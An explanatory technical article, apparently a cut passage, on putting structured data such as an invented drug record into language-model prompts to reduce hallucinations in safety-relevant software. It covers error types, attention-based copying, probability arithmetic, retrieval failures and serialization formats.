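# Structured data in the prompt as a way to limit language model errors in safety-relevant software

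## Structured data in a prompt and the errors it is meant to prevent

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers now build these models into software that answers questions about medicines, machinery and other subjects where a wrong answer can hurt someone. One common way to keep the answers accurate is to put the relevant data into the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. The software looks up a record in a database, adds it to the prompt and tells the model to answer from it. Developers want the reply to follow the record rather than what the model learned in training.

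Models handle text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare drug name may take several. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. The *context window* is all the text the model can take into account when it produces the next token. It includes the instructions, the user's question, any data the developer has added, and the reply so far. Its length is limited, so adding data leaves less room for everything else.

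A language model has to rely on its training for any information that the context window does not supply. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *parametric memory* for what a model stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and notes that developers cannot easily extend or revise this memory. For example, they cannot open it and correct a single drug dose.

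Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge*, define structured data as information that adheres to a predefined schema. A schema describes the fields a record may have, with their types, units and allowed values. Structured data includes tables, records in JSON (a text notation that pairs field names with values), and sets of triples, each of which links a subject to an object through a named relation ("Drug A, maximum daily dose, 60 mg"). Lin and colleagues name four weaknesses that lead developers to add outside data: the model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date, it produces false statements, it lacks specialist knowledge, and users cannot see where its answers come from. They also warn that developers usually have to turn the data into text or symbols for the model, and that this step, known as serialization, can lose or distort information.

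### The Drug A record

An invented drug makes the practice easier to follow. Suppose that a hospital's software holds this record:

```
{
  "drug": "Drug A",
  "max_single_dose_mg": 20,
  "max_daily_dose_mg": 60,
  "min_interval_h": 6,
  "renal_adjustment": null,
  "source": "Example Formulary",
  "review_date": "2026-03-01"
}
```

When a nurse asks for a dosing schedule, the software fetches the record, places it in the prompt with her question and tells the model to use nothing else. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) uses a similar prompt for models that turn triples into sentences. It forbids them to add, omit or infer anything, and includes the instruction "Preserve all numbers, dates, and values exactly as given."

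The record sets limits but contains no recommended dose, so more than one schedule satisfies it. Both 20 mg every eight hours and 15 mg every six hours add up to 60 mg a day. A schedule of 20 mg every six hours adds up to 80 mg, which exceeds the daily limit even though the dose and the interval are each permitted. Even with a record this small, the model therefore has to do some arithmetic as well as copy values.

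The field for renal adjustment, a change of dose for patients with poor kidney function, holds *null*, which marks an empty value in JSON. The record does not show whether such patients need no adjustment or whether nobody has entered one.

### Kinds of error

A reply can agree with the record and still be wrong. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls agreement with the supplied source *faithfulness* and agreement with world knowledge *factuality*. It notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which makes the two terms equivalent. The difference matters in dosing software because a record can be out of date. Suppose the record gives a daily maximum of 60 mg for Drug A, but the manufacturer lowered it to 40 mg after the review date. A reply of 60 mg is then faithful but false. If the model instead gives 40 mg from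 parametric memory, the reply is true, but it is unfaithful and the hospital cannot trace it to any record it holds. Data in the prompt can improve faithfulness directly, but they improve factuality only to the extent that they are correct.

Unfaithful replies go wrong in more than one way:

- A *contradiction* conflicts with the data. The reply gives the maximum daily dose of Drug A as 80 mg.
- An *unsupported addition* has no basis in the data, which neither confirm nor refute it. The reply tells the nurse to give Drug A with food.
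- An *omission* leaves out a relevant fact that the data contain. The reply allows up to three doses of 20 mg a day and leaves out the six-hour interval, so a nurse who follows it could give two doses an hour apart.

The advice about food might be correct. Ji and colleagues observe that such additions sometimes provide true and useful background, but that most researchers still treat them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. That caution may be excessive in a chat about tennis players, but it seems right for a dosing schedule, because the nurse can't tell which sentences came from the formulary.

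Researchers disagree on whether an omission counts as a hallucination. The term usually covers contradictions and unsupported additions. *HAD* (2025), which presents models that detect hallucinations, also includes omissions when the task calls for a complete account of the source. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has a model mark the faulty words in a text and label each fault. This method is poorly suited to omissions because a missing fact leaves no words to mark.

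| Error | Ji and colleagues | *HAD* | *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Intrinsic hallucination | Contradiction with input content | Incorrect fact |
| Unsupported addition | Extrinsic hallucination | Baseless information | Not checkable |
| Omission | Outside both types | Information omission | No label of its own |

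*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation* also has a label for misleading text, which covers wording that contradicts no single field but still leaves a false impression. The other schemes handle such wording less well. "Drug A is usually well tolerated at 60 mg" might be an example, since it makes the maximum dose sound like a recommended one.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlap between such schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. A later survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), again sorts hallucinations by factuality and faithfulness. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors it includes. It is safer to count omissions separately, as *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) does by asking its evaluating model one yes-or-no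 question about added facts and another about missing ones. Added and missing facts also need different checks. A program can compare every number in a reply with the record, but it can detect a missing interval only if someone has listed the interval among the facts that each reply must contain.

### Why a wrong dose is hard to notice

Safety-relevant software is software whose wrong output can contribute to injury, death or comparable harm. Ji and colleagues give the example of machine-translated medicine instructions, where a hallucinated instruction could endanger a patient's life. They add that hallucinated text tends to read as fluently as correct text and is hard to catch at first glance. Older software often failed visibly, with an error code or a blank field. A model that gets the dose of Drug A wrong produces a well-formed sentence with a plausible number, such as "Give 20 mg every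 six hours." That sentence reads at least as clearly as the correct schedule, and both figures match the record exactly.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because everything on the screen may be true. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, gives the example of a source text on bacterial meningitis that prescribes an antibiotic and a dose of dexamethasone, given shortly before or with the first antibiotic dose to reduce the risk of complications. A model's summary might include the antibiotic with its correct dose and interval but omit the dexamethasone. A reader who has not seen the source has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

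The same article argues that errors of this kind follow from the way models generate text. A model might reproduce a fact from its prompt correctly 99 percent of the time (an illustrative figure, not a measured one). If every schedule depended on one such fact, a hospital that requested 200 schedules a day would get about two wrong ones. Human review catches some of these errors, but reviewers get tired, and the article cites studies in which people trusted automated answers that were wrong. A tool that is nearly always right may well make this worse, since it gives the nurse little practice in finding errors.

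### From templates to tool calls

Programs wrote text from records long before language models existed. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) defines data-to-text generation as producing comprehensible text from structured input, and describes the early systems as pipelines of modules that mostly ran on hand-written rules. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) lists weather forecasts for offshore oil platforms, summaries of patient data, and reports on babies in neonatal care that varied in technical detail for the doctor, the nurse and the parent. It also describes how the Los Angeles Times became the first newspaper to report an earthquake near Beverly Hills in March 2014, within three minutes, because a program had filled the gaps in a prepared text with the registered time, place and strength. Such a program can repeat a wrong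 reading, but it cannot add an earthquake that is not in its data.

Neural networks can write more natural prose than templates, but they don't guarantee that it matches the data. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, trained networks to summarize basketball games from statistical tables that averaged 628 records per game. They then used a second program to extract the facts stated in each summary and check them against the table. About 72 percent of the facts extracted from the best network's summaries matched, compared with 99 percent for a simple template. The extraction program made some mistakes (even summaries by professional writers scored only about 92 percent), but these cannot account for such a large gap. Although the network was less accurate, it scored roughly twice as high as the template on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human wording.

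One of the network's summaries contradicts the table on the two teams' win and loss records. It also adds that a team won "in front of their home crowd", which the table does not support. These networks were tiny by present standards, so we can infer little about current models from their error rates.

Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. Their system searched an index of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia, joined each retrieved passage to the user's question and passed the combined text to a language model. Human raters compared 452 pairs of generated quiz questions and judged the retrieval system more factual in 42.7 percent of pairs and the same kind of model without retrieval more factual in 7.1 percent. The passages were prose, but developers now use the same arrangement for records. They keep the knowledge in a store outside the model and can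 change what the model has to work with by changing the store.

The paper also reports that, on one set of questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8 percent of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably with help from parametric memory. The paper presents this as an advantage, which it is for trivia, but the same behavior is a risk in dosing software. If the model can fill a gap in the passages from memory, it can fill the null in Drug A's renal field in the same way, and the reply will not show which source it used.

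The practice now takes the form of tool calls, in which the model itself generates the request for data. OpenAI's developer guide, *function calling*, describes five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools; the model returns a call, for example to a function that looks up a drug; the application runs the function; it sends back the result; and the model writes its answer or makes further calls. The result is typically a string, often JSON, and the guide says the model "will interpret that string as needed". The record of Drug A therefore still enters the context window as text, which the model can misread like any other text. The tool definitions also take up space in the context window.

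A tool call can also introduce a new error, because the model fills in the name of the drug. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply arguments that the application already has. If the nurse has opened the page for Drug A, the code should pass that drug's identifier directly to the tool.

### Where software can limit the model

Developers can limit the behaviour of a system built on a language model through its input data, its output format, and the code outside the model.

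Limits on incoming data govern which record the model receives, which fields it contains and what condition it is in. *Structured Output*, part of the documentation for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, gives the example of a weather service that stops supplying humidity. The code checks the result against its schema, finds the missing field and returns an error, so the model does not receive an incomplete reading. A hospital could likewise return an error when a drug record lacks a minimum interval between doses. A complete record in the prompt is still a soft constraint, meaning that it makes some outputs less likely but does not rule them out.

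A developer can limit the form of the model's output, for example by requiring a JSON object with a number for the dose and a number for the interval. Constrained decoding enforces this by blocking tokens that would break the schema, but a reply that fits the schema can still give a wrong dose, such as 200 mg. Constraining the output is easily confused with structured input because both can use JSON. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) states that the structured content of a tool result is unrelated to schema-constrained generation by a model.

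Code outside the model can catch that dose if it has its own copy of the record. The protocol's documentation describes two channels for each tool result, one carrying text for the model and the other carrying the same values as data for the application. The hospital's software can therefore take the dose and interval from the model's reply, calculate the daily total and compare it with the 60 mg in the record. For "20 mg every six hours" it would get 80 mg and could withhold the schedule before the nurse saw it.

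## How data in the prompt change what the model is likely to say

A record in the prompt can affect the reply only by changing how probable each next token is. Suppose the nurse asks for the maximum single dose of Drug A, and the reply so far is "The maximum single dose in milligrams is". The next token should be "20", as in the record. The model is more likely to produce "20" the more the record raises that token's score and the less the model's training favors other numbers.

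### From record to scores

The software serializes the record as text, so the relevant line becomes `"max_single_dose_mg": 20`. The database stores 20 as the value of one field for one drug, but in the prompt it is a token that comes shortly after a field name. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) points out that a model processes all its input tokens uniformly as one flat sequence, without explicit information about their source or their role in the original structure. The model has to infer from position and wording which field 20 belongs to.

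The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while a *feed-forward network* transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector (Tan, Huang and colleagues, *InterpDetect*, 2025). After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. The score for the token "20" is therefore roughly a sum of contributions, some from the prompt and some from training.

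### Copying by attention

An attention head gives each earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head that puts most of its weight on the token "20" in the record can raise the score of "20" as the next token.

The *induction head* is the copying mechanism that researchers understand best. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes it as the second of two heads in different layers. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token. The induction head can then find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. If B followed A earlier in the prompt and A appears again, the pair of heads predicts B. When a reply repeats the field name, the model can copy the "20" this way without any knowledge of drugs.

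Experiments that disable induction heads show that copying depends on them, at least in small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic sequences with the output of every induction head set to zero. The accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance, but its accuracy dropped severely. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

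A reply to a nurse will often not repeat the field name. For example, "The most you can give at once is" shares almost no tokens with `max_single_dose_mg`, so simple pattern matching helps little. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes *retrieval heads*, attention heads that copy the passage needed to answer a question, even from far back in the prompt. It cites earlier work in which masking these heads, but not others, sharply reduced factual accuracy on long prompts. Retrieval heads make up less than 5 percent of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) adds that a fixed list of these heads does not capture how retrieval changes from one generated token to the next.

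A model may paraphrase a warning and still be correct, but it has to copy a dose exactly, because a number close to 20 is a different dose. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish attention heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that standard models with 1.7 billion parameters became worse at repeating a random sequence as the original moved further back in the text, even within the length they had trained on.

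Even an irrelevant token gets a higher score when it appears in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with prompts that contained an unrelated fact or a single random word. The models typically gave the stray word a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 when it was not in the prompt, and including it could multiply that probability by 10 to 100. The researchers traced the effect to roughly 3 to 10 percent of attention heads, depending on the type of fact. When they switched off 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for questions about capital cities, the distracting word fell from an average rank of about 38th among candidate tokens to about 1,290th.

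The record of Drug A therefore raises the probability of more than one number. It contains 60 and 6 as well as 20, and all three are plausible answers to a question about dosing.

### Memory in the feed-forward layers

Researchers usually locate much of a model's parametric memory in its feed-forward networks. Building on this, *ReDeEP* (2024) proposed that hallucinations arise when copying heads bring in too little of the supplied text and certain feed-forward layers add too much from training. The paper supported this account with interventions on both the heads and the layers.

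Tan and colleagues tested the account on Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, with questions about company financial reports. They measured how far each feed-forward network shifts the prediction by comparing the token probabilities implied by the vectors just before and just after it. The later networks shifted the prediction more in hallucinated answers than in truthful ones. However, they did not find the link between copying heads and hallucination that *ReDeEP* had found in Llama models.

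Feed-forward layers evidently help with copying from the prompt as well as remembering, so their role is not cleanly separate from that of attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in several small models and, separately, the feed-forward block in the same layer. In the smallest model, Pythia-70m, a score for copying from the prompt fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the block.

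*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, although the core principle of matching repeated patterns remains. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared 12 models and found that learning from a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on heads that encode the task, especially in the larger models, and less on induction heads. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) edited an early internal vector in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B but left the written instruction unchanged. The same heads then responded to a different fact in the supplied graph. A model given a correct record and a correct instruction can thus still select the wrong field if its internal representation of the task is wrong.

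When the prompt contradicts what a model memorized in training, the model seems to settle on an answer only in its later layers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement about a capital city and then asked for the capital. They estimated after each layer whether the model favored the answer in the prompt or the memorized one, and the two separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Larger models tended to favor memory more, which matters when a record in the prompt contradicts the training data. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters. This kind of work requires access to a model's internal vectors, so it provides little direct evidence about the closed models behind many commercial products.

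### From scores to probabilities

The model turns scores into probabilities with a function called *softmax*. For token *i* with score *s_i*, in a vocabulary of *V* tokens:

```
p(token i) = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + ... + exp(s_V)]
```

Here exp(*s*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*. The function makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

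As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model has only three possible tokens for the dose of Drug A. Without the record, their scores are 2 for "40", 1 for "20" and 0 for "10". The token "40" may score highest because the training data included a similar drug with a 40 mg dose. The record adds 6 to the score of "20" and leaves the other scores unchanged.

| Next token | Score without record | Probability | Score with record | Probability |
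|---|---|---|---|---|
| "40" | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.007 |
| "20" | 1 | 0.245 | 7 | 0.992 |
| "10" | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.001 |

Adding 6 to a token's score multiplies its odds by exp(6), or about 403. The correct dose goes from second most likely to almost certain, although the model's parameters have not changed.

Most answers consist of several tokens. The probability of an entire answer, given the question and the data, is a product:

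```
p(answer | question, data) =
    p(token 1 | question, data)
  × p(token 2 | question, data, token 1)
  × ...
  × p(token n | question, data, tokens 1 to n−1)
```

The vertical bar means "given". The data appear in every factor, so they can influence each token of the reply. Earlier tokens can also influence later ones, so a wrong number early in a dosing schedule can affect the numbers after it.

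A boost of 6 is larger than the 4.8 that Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They tested how a preceding sentence changes the score of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is". A sentence that stated the answer raised the score by 4.8, "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. These figures give only a rough idea of scale, because they come from one query and the study used base models of at most 8 billion parameters. With a boost of 4.8, the probability of "20" in the example would be 0.975.

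The irrelevant sentences did harm indirectly. Kukreja and colleagues found that certain attention heads shifted part of their attention from the question to the added text and then contributed less to the correct answer. Extra fields in a drug record could plausibly have the same effect.

The example also leaves out the other numbers in the record. If "60" started with a score of 0 and gained 3 from appearing in the prompt, the probability of "20" would fall from 0.992 to 0.975, even if "20" got the full boost of 6.

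### Soft and hard constraints

With the record in place, "40" still has a probability of about 0.0067. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will give the wrong dose of 40 mg in about one reply in 150. A stronger boost makes this rarer but cannot rule it out, because exp(*s*) is above zero for any finite score. A boost of 15 would still leave the wrong doses with about one chance in a million. Data in the prompt are therefore only a soft constraint. Better records, clearer field names and firmer instructions are too, because they all work by changing scores.

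A *hard constraint* is a rule in code that makes some outputs impossible. The code can reject a finished reply, or it can use constrained decoding, which sets the score of a forbidden token to minus infinity so that softmax gives it a probability of exactly zero. This guarantees only what the rule covers, so a reply that fits its schema can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) includes examples such as a record that passed its schema check even though the model had changed "country music artist" to "American country music artist", which the source did not support.

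### Errors across many fields

A medication summary may contain many numbers, so an error somewhere in it is more likely than an error in any one number. If a reply contains 20 fields and each has a 0.992 probability of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all are correct is about 86 percent (0.9924 to the power of 20, using the unrounded figure). About one summary in seven would contain at least one error. With 100 fields, the chance of a fully correct reply would be about 47 percent. These results are very sensitive to the probability for each field. With the boost of 4.8, the chance that all 20 fields are correct falls to 61 percent.

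Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that copies from the wrong drug's record may get every field wrong at once. If the error rate per field stays at 0.76 percent overall, such clustering raises the share of fully correct summaries, because the errors fall on fewer of them. The share can range from 84.8 percent, if no summary has more than one error, to 99.2 percent, if every summary with an error has all its fields wrong. The estimate of 86 percent, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case, provided that the rate per field is right. That rate rises if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

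Studies of extraction, the reverse task of turning documents into records, show the gap between partly and fully correct output. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's product and report 90.42 percent accuracy for individual objects but 62.67 percent for whole outputs. They also warn that software may store a wrong value and use it in later reasoning, so one error can cause others. In *ExtractBench* (2026), six models got 72.9 percent of fields right when they produced valid JSON. They passed 56.3 percent of fields on the simplest schema, which had 13 fields, and produced no valid output on the largest, which had 369. The failure on the largest schema was one of format, so it does not show small errors adding up. Extraction from long documents is also harder than copying from a short record, so these rates should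 not be applied to Drug A.

### Always taking the most probable token

Developers can set the software to take the most probable token at every step, which is called *greedy decoding*. This removes the random draw. In the example with the record, "20" is the most probable token, so the one-in-150 error disappears. If the correct value ranks first in all 20 fields, all 20 come out right.

However, greedy decoding does not change the scores. Without the record, it would give 40 mg every time, whereas random sampling would at least give 20 mg in about a quarter of replies. Greedy decoding would also always give 40 mg if the record had too little influence. For example, if the record raised the score of "20" by only 0.5, to 1.5, the score of "40" would still be higher at 2, although sampling would pick "20" about 35 percent of the time.

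Errors under greedy decoding therefore depend on the prompt rather than on chance. This helps with testing, because a prompt that produced a wrong answer should produce it again. But running one prompt a thousand times doesn't show how the model will respond to others, and a small change in wording or field order could give a different token the highest score. Data in the prompt are still a soft constraint, because no rule prevents "40" from having the highest score.

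### Wrong answers with the right data in the prompt

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked for the internal causes of such errors. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat 5,000 questions about films from MetaQA, a set of questions answerable from a graph of facts, with up to 20 triples for each question. The triples included the answer, a setup called *oracle context*, so a failed search could not explain a mistake. They also used greedy decoding, which ruled out random sampling as a cause.

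The study labeled an answer as hallucinated if it did not match the reference answer closely enough. An incomplete answer could therefore get this label even if it neither contradicted the supplied data nor added to them. But the threshold was lenient (an overlap score of 0.3 out of 1 was enough to pass), so some partly wrong answers counted as correct.

The researchers then computed two measures for each answer. *Structural Shortcut Reliance* (SSR) compares the attention that goes to the triples on the shortest path between question and answer with the attention that goes to the rest of the input:

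```
SSR = 1/(L · H · |A|) × Σ (α_core − α_rest)
```

The sum runs over all *L* layers, all *H* heads in each layer and all |*A*| tokens of the answer. The two α values are shares of attention that add up to 1, so SSR lies between −1 and 1. For a question about the maximum single dose of Drug A, the core would be the triple "Drug A, maximum single dose, 20 mg".

The *Semantic Alignment Score* (SAS) measures how closely the model's internal vectors resemble the supporting data while it writes the answer:

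```
SAS = 1/T × Σ_t max_U cos(h_t, g_U)
```

Here *h_t* is the vector for answer token *t* in a layer near the end of the model, *g_U* is a vector for one supporting triple *U*, and *T* is the number of answer tokens. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For each token, the formula takes the highest cosine among the triples, then averages these values over the answer.

Li and colleagues split the answers into four groups at the median of each measure. They repeated the analysis on questions that require two linked triples and on 2,000 questions about tables. The table gives the percentage of answers they labeled as hallucinated.

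| Group | One triple | Two linked triples | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| High SSR, high SAS | 9.5 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| Low SSR, high SAS | 5.0 | 14.8 | 80.9 |
| Low SSR, low SAS | 22.2 | 18.4 | 87.5 |
| High SSR, low SAS | 10.9 | 54.4 | 85.9 |

Some researchers conclude that a model hallucinates because its attention concentrates on shortcuts and its feed-forward layers fail to ground the answer in the data in the prompt, so it falls back on parametric memory.

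The evidence for the first failure is weak. On the main task, the worst group had low shortcut reliance, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. With two linked triples, the worst group had high reliance. The labels "high" and "low" also exaggerate the difference on the main task, where the groups averaged about 0.75 and 0.70. If the two shares of attention cover the whole input, an assumption built into the formula, those values mean that about 88 and 85 percent of attention went to the core triples. For a question that needs one triple, the core is the fact that answers it. It seems odd to treat attention to that fact as a shortcut, since a nurse who asked for the maximum single dose would want the model to use that field.

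The evidence for the second failure is somewhat stronger. In all three settings, the lowest error rate was in a group with high SAS and the highest in a group with low SAS. But SAS comes from a vector that already combines the output of attention and feed-forward layers, so it can't show which of them failed. A low score also doesn't show that the wrong answer came from memory. The study is observational, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so establishing a cause would require interventions.

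Both measures predict hallucination poorly on their own. The correlation with hallucination was 0.05 in absolute value for SSR and 0.15 for SAS, or about 0.3 and 2 percent of the variation. With 5,000 answers, even correlations this small are statistically significant. A classifier trained on both measures did much better, with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for SSR alone and 0.63 for SAS alone. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The two measures together may therefore be useful for flagging answers, even if the proposed explanation is wrong.

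The error rates don't depend on that explanation. Even in the best group, with the answer in the prompt and no random sampling, the model failed on one question in 20. But Llama-2-7b-chat dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. Li and colleagues report the same general pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B but give no hallucination rates for them. The range of 5.0 to 22.2 percent therefore applies only to the older model.

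## Choosing, formatting and limiting the data

Li and colleagues gave the model the triples that contained the answer, but a hospital's software has to find the right record itself. It identifies the drug, fetches the record, drops the fields that the question does not need, checks that units, source and date are present, and writes the result as text. A mistake at any of these steps puts wrong or incomplete data in the prompt, and a model that is faithful to the prompt will repeat the mistake to the nurse.

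### Identifying the drug

The nurse may type a brand name, an abbreviation or a misspelling, and the software has to map it to one entry in the formulary. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (Abdullah and Mamun, 2026) reports how often this goes wrong in a hard case, handwritten prescriptions from Bangladesh. The phone app it tested, which contains no language model, reads a prescription, converts each brand name to its active ingredients and looks up known interactions. On lines from real prescriptions, the app accepted the correct ingredient in 36.0 percent of cases and a wrong one in 2.2 percent, and left the rest to a person. About 6 percent of the readings it accepted were therefore wrong. The sample was small, and the 95 percent interval for the 2.2 percent figure runs from 0.6 to 7.8 percent.

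The app displays the question "Is this X?" when its confidence in a reading is fairly high but too low to accept the reading without confirmation. This helps only if the person checks carefully. In one simulated run, the researcher playing the physician confirmed "Relaxo" for a line that read "Rolac 25", and the app warned of an interaction between two drugs that nobody had prescribed together. That mistake caused a false alarm, but a similar one could hide a real interaction.

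Correct names can also fail to match. One of the app's sources listed "ceftriaxone sodium" and another "ceftriaxone". A lookup under an unmatched name finds no interactions, so an unsafe combination can look safe. Before Abdullah and Mamun wrote code to reconcile such variants, 39.3 percent of the ingredients in their dictionary appeared in the interaction table; afterwards 60.6 percent did. Their code also proposed 48 spelling corrections based on similarity. They reviewed all 48 and blocked three, including one that would have changed sodium carbonate to sodium bicarbonate.

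If developers let the language model resolve the name instead, it may match an unknown name to a drug it remembers. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examined 70 responses in which models had treated invented drugs as real. In 78.56 percent of them, annotators could trace some of the information to real drugs, often because the model had taken the invented name for an alias or brand name. The sample contained only responses that had already accepted the invented drug, so this figure does not measure how often models confuse invented drugs with real ones. Still, the finding suggests that a model asked about a misspelled "Drug A" might describe some other drug without any sign of doubt.

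### Fetching the record

The safest way to fetch a record is by exact key, such as the formulary's own number for Drug A, because the database then returns either that record or nothing. *MixRx* (2026) criticizes lookup tables as rigid because they need perfect spelling and a complete list of synonyms, abbreviations and hospital slang, which emergency staff can't be expected to supply. That is a fair complaint about usability, but for dosing an empty result is a fairly good way to fail, because the software can detect it and show the nurse a list to choose from.

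A database query that selects records by their properties, such as all drugs of a certain class, can miss a record without raising an error. *MALADE* (2024), which describes a system that looks for side effects in drug labels, reports that the system's search for typical antipsychotics missed fluphenazine because the source database labeled it as a phenothiazine, which is a subclass. If the formulary filed Drug A under a subclass, a query for the wider class would miss it in the same way, and a reply based on the results would look complete.

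Similarity search converts the question and every record into vectors and returns the records whose vectors are closest to the question's. It tolerates misspellings and paraphrases. But unless the developer sets a minimum similarity score, it returns records even when the formulary has no entry for the drug.

Suppose the formulary also lists Drug A XR, an extended-release form with a maximum single dose of 60 mg. The two records have the same fields and nearly identical names, so the search may well rank the XR record first. The model then gives 60 mg as the maximum single dose of Drug A, three times the true limit. The reply matches the record in the prompt, so a program that checks it against that record will approve it. The software can prevent this by comparing the identifier in the fetched record with that of the drug on the nurse's screen and stopping if they differ.

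### Filtering fields and adding context

A formulary entry may contain dozens of fields, and most questions need only a few. Filtering the fields saves space and removes distracting numbers, but it can cause omissions. If the filter keeps only fields with "dose" in their names, it drops `min_interval_h`, so the model doesn't receive the minimum interval between doses and can't report it. A fixed list of fields for each type of question, written by a pharmacist, is easier to check than a relevance score.

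*HYVE* (Tan, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco system that shortens network data before they reach the model. The system keeps the complete data in a temporary database, indicates in the prompt that more entries exist, and lets the model query them. In a test with 700 samples, GPT-4.1 scored poorly on 30.6 percent when it received the raw data and did almost perfectly with HYVE, which used 53 percent fewer tokens. The researchers were testing their employer's product, and the data were network measurements rather than drug records. Still, it seems sensible to keep what the filter removes and to tell the model that data are missing.

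Each value has to keep its unit, source and date. A field named `max_single_dose` with the value 20 leaves the model to guess between milligrams and milliliters. If one database stores micrograms and another milligrams, code should convert the values to a single unit before adding them to the prompt. Without the review date, neither the model nor the nurse can tell that a record is three years old.

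### Writing the record as text

The record of Drug A can enter the prompt as JSON, as a row of a table or as prose:

```
JSON
{"drug":"Drug A","max_single_dose_mg":20,"max_daily_dose_mg":60,"min_interval_h":6,"renal_adjustment":null,"source":"Example Formulary","review_date":"2026-03-01"}

Table row with header
drug,max_single_dose_mg,max_daily_dose_mg,min_interval_h,renal_adjustment,source,review_date
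Drug A,20,60,6,,Example Formulary,2026-03-01

Prose
According to the Example Formulary (reviewed 2026-03-01), the maximum single dose of Drug A is 20 mg, the maximum daily dose is 60 mg and the minimum interval between doses is 6 hours. The entry for renal adjustment is empty.
```

| | JSON | Table row | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters for one record | 163 | 137, with header | 225 |
| Characters for 50 such records | about 8,200 | about 2,300 | about 11,300 |
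| Number or text | The number 20 differs from the text "20" | No distinction | No distinction |
| Empty value | Explicit null | Empty cell | Only if the template mentions it |
| Nested data | Yes | Extra columns or a second table | Extra clauses |

Providers charge by the token, and character counts are only a rough guide to token counts. Prose consists mostly of common one-token words, while the quotation marks, underscores and unusual field names in JSON add tokens. The gap between JSON and prose is therefore probably smaller in tokens than in characters. The table saves the most tokens when there are many records, because it gives the field names only once.

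That saving comes with a greater distance between values and their column names. In the last row of a 50-row table, the value 20 appears more than 2,000 characters after its column name, and the model has to match the two by counting commas. If the code that writes the table skips the empty cell for renal adjustment, every later value in that row moves one column to the left. In JSON, the field name comes directly before the value, which suits the copying mechanisms described earlier. Prose also keeps them together, but someone has to write the template, and if it omits the empty field, the prompt no longer shows that no value was recorded.

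The renal field might hold one daily limit for moderate kidney disease and another for severe disease, each with its own interval. JSON can nest these limits inside the field, while a table needs either a column for every combination or a second table that the model has to join to the first.

### Experiments on format

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) reports 9,649 trials with 11 models, mostly on writing SQL database queries. McMillan gave the models a description of the database's tables in one of four formats: JSON, YAML (which uses indentation instead of brackets), Markdown, or TOON, a compact notation designed to save tokens. A query passed if its results overlapped almost completely with the correct ones.

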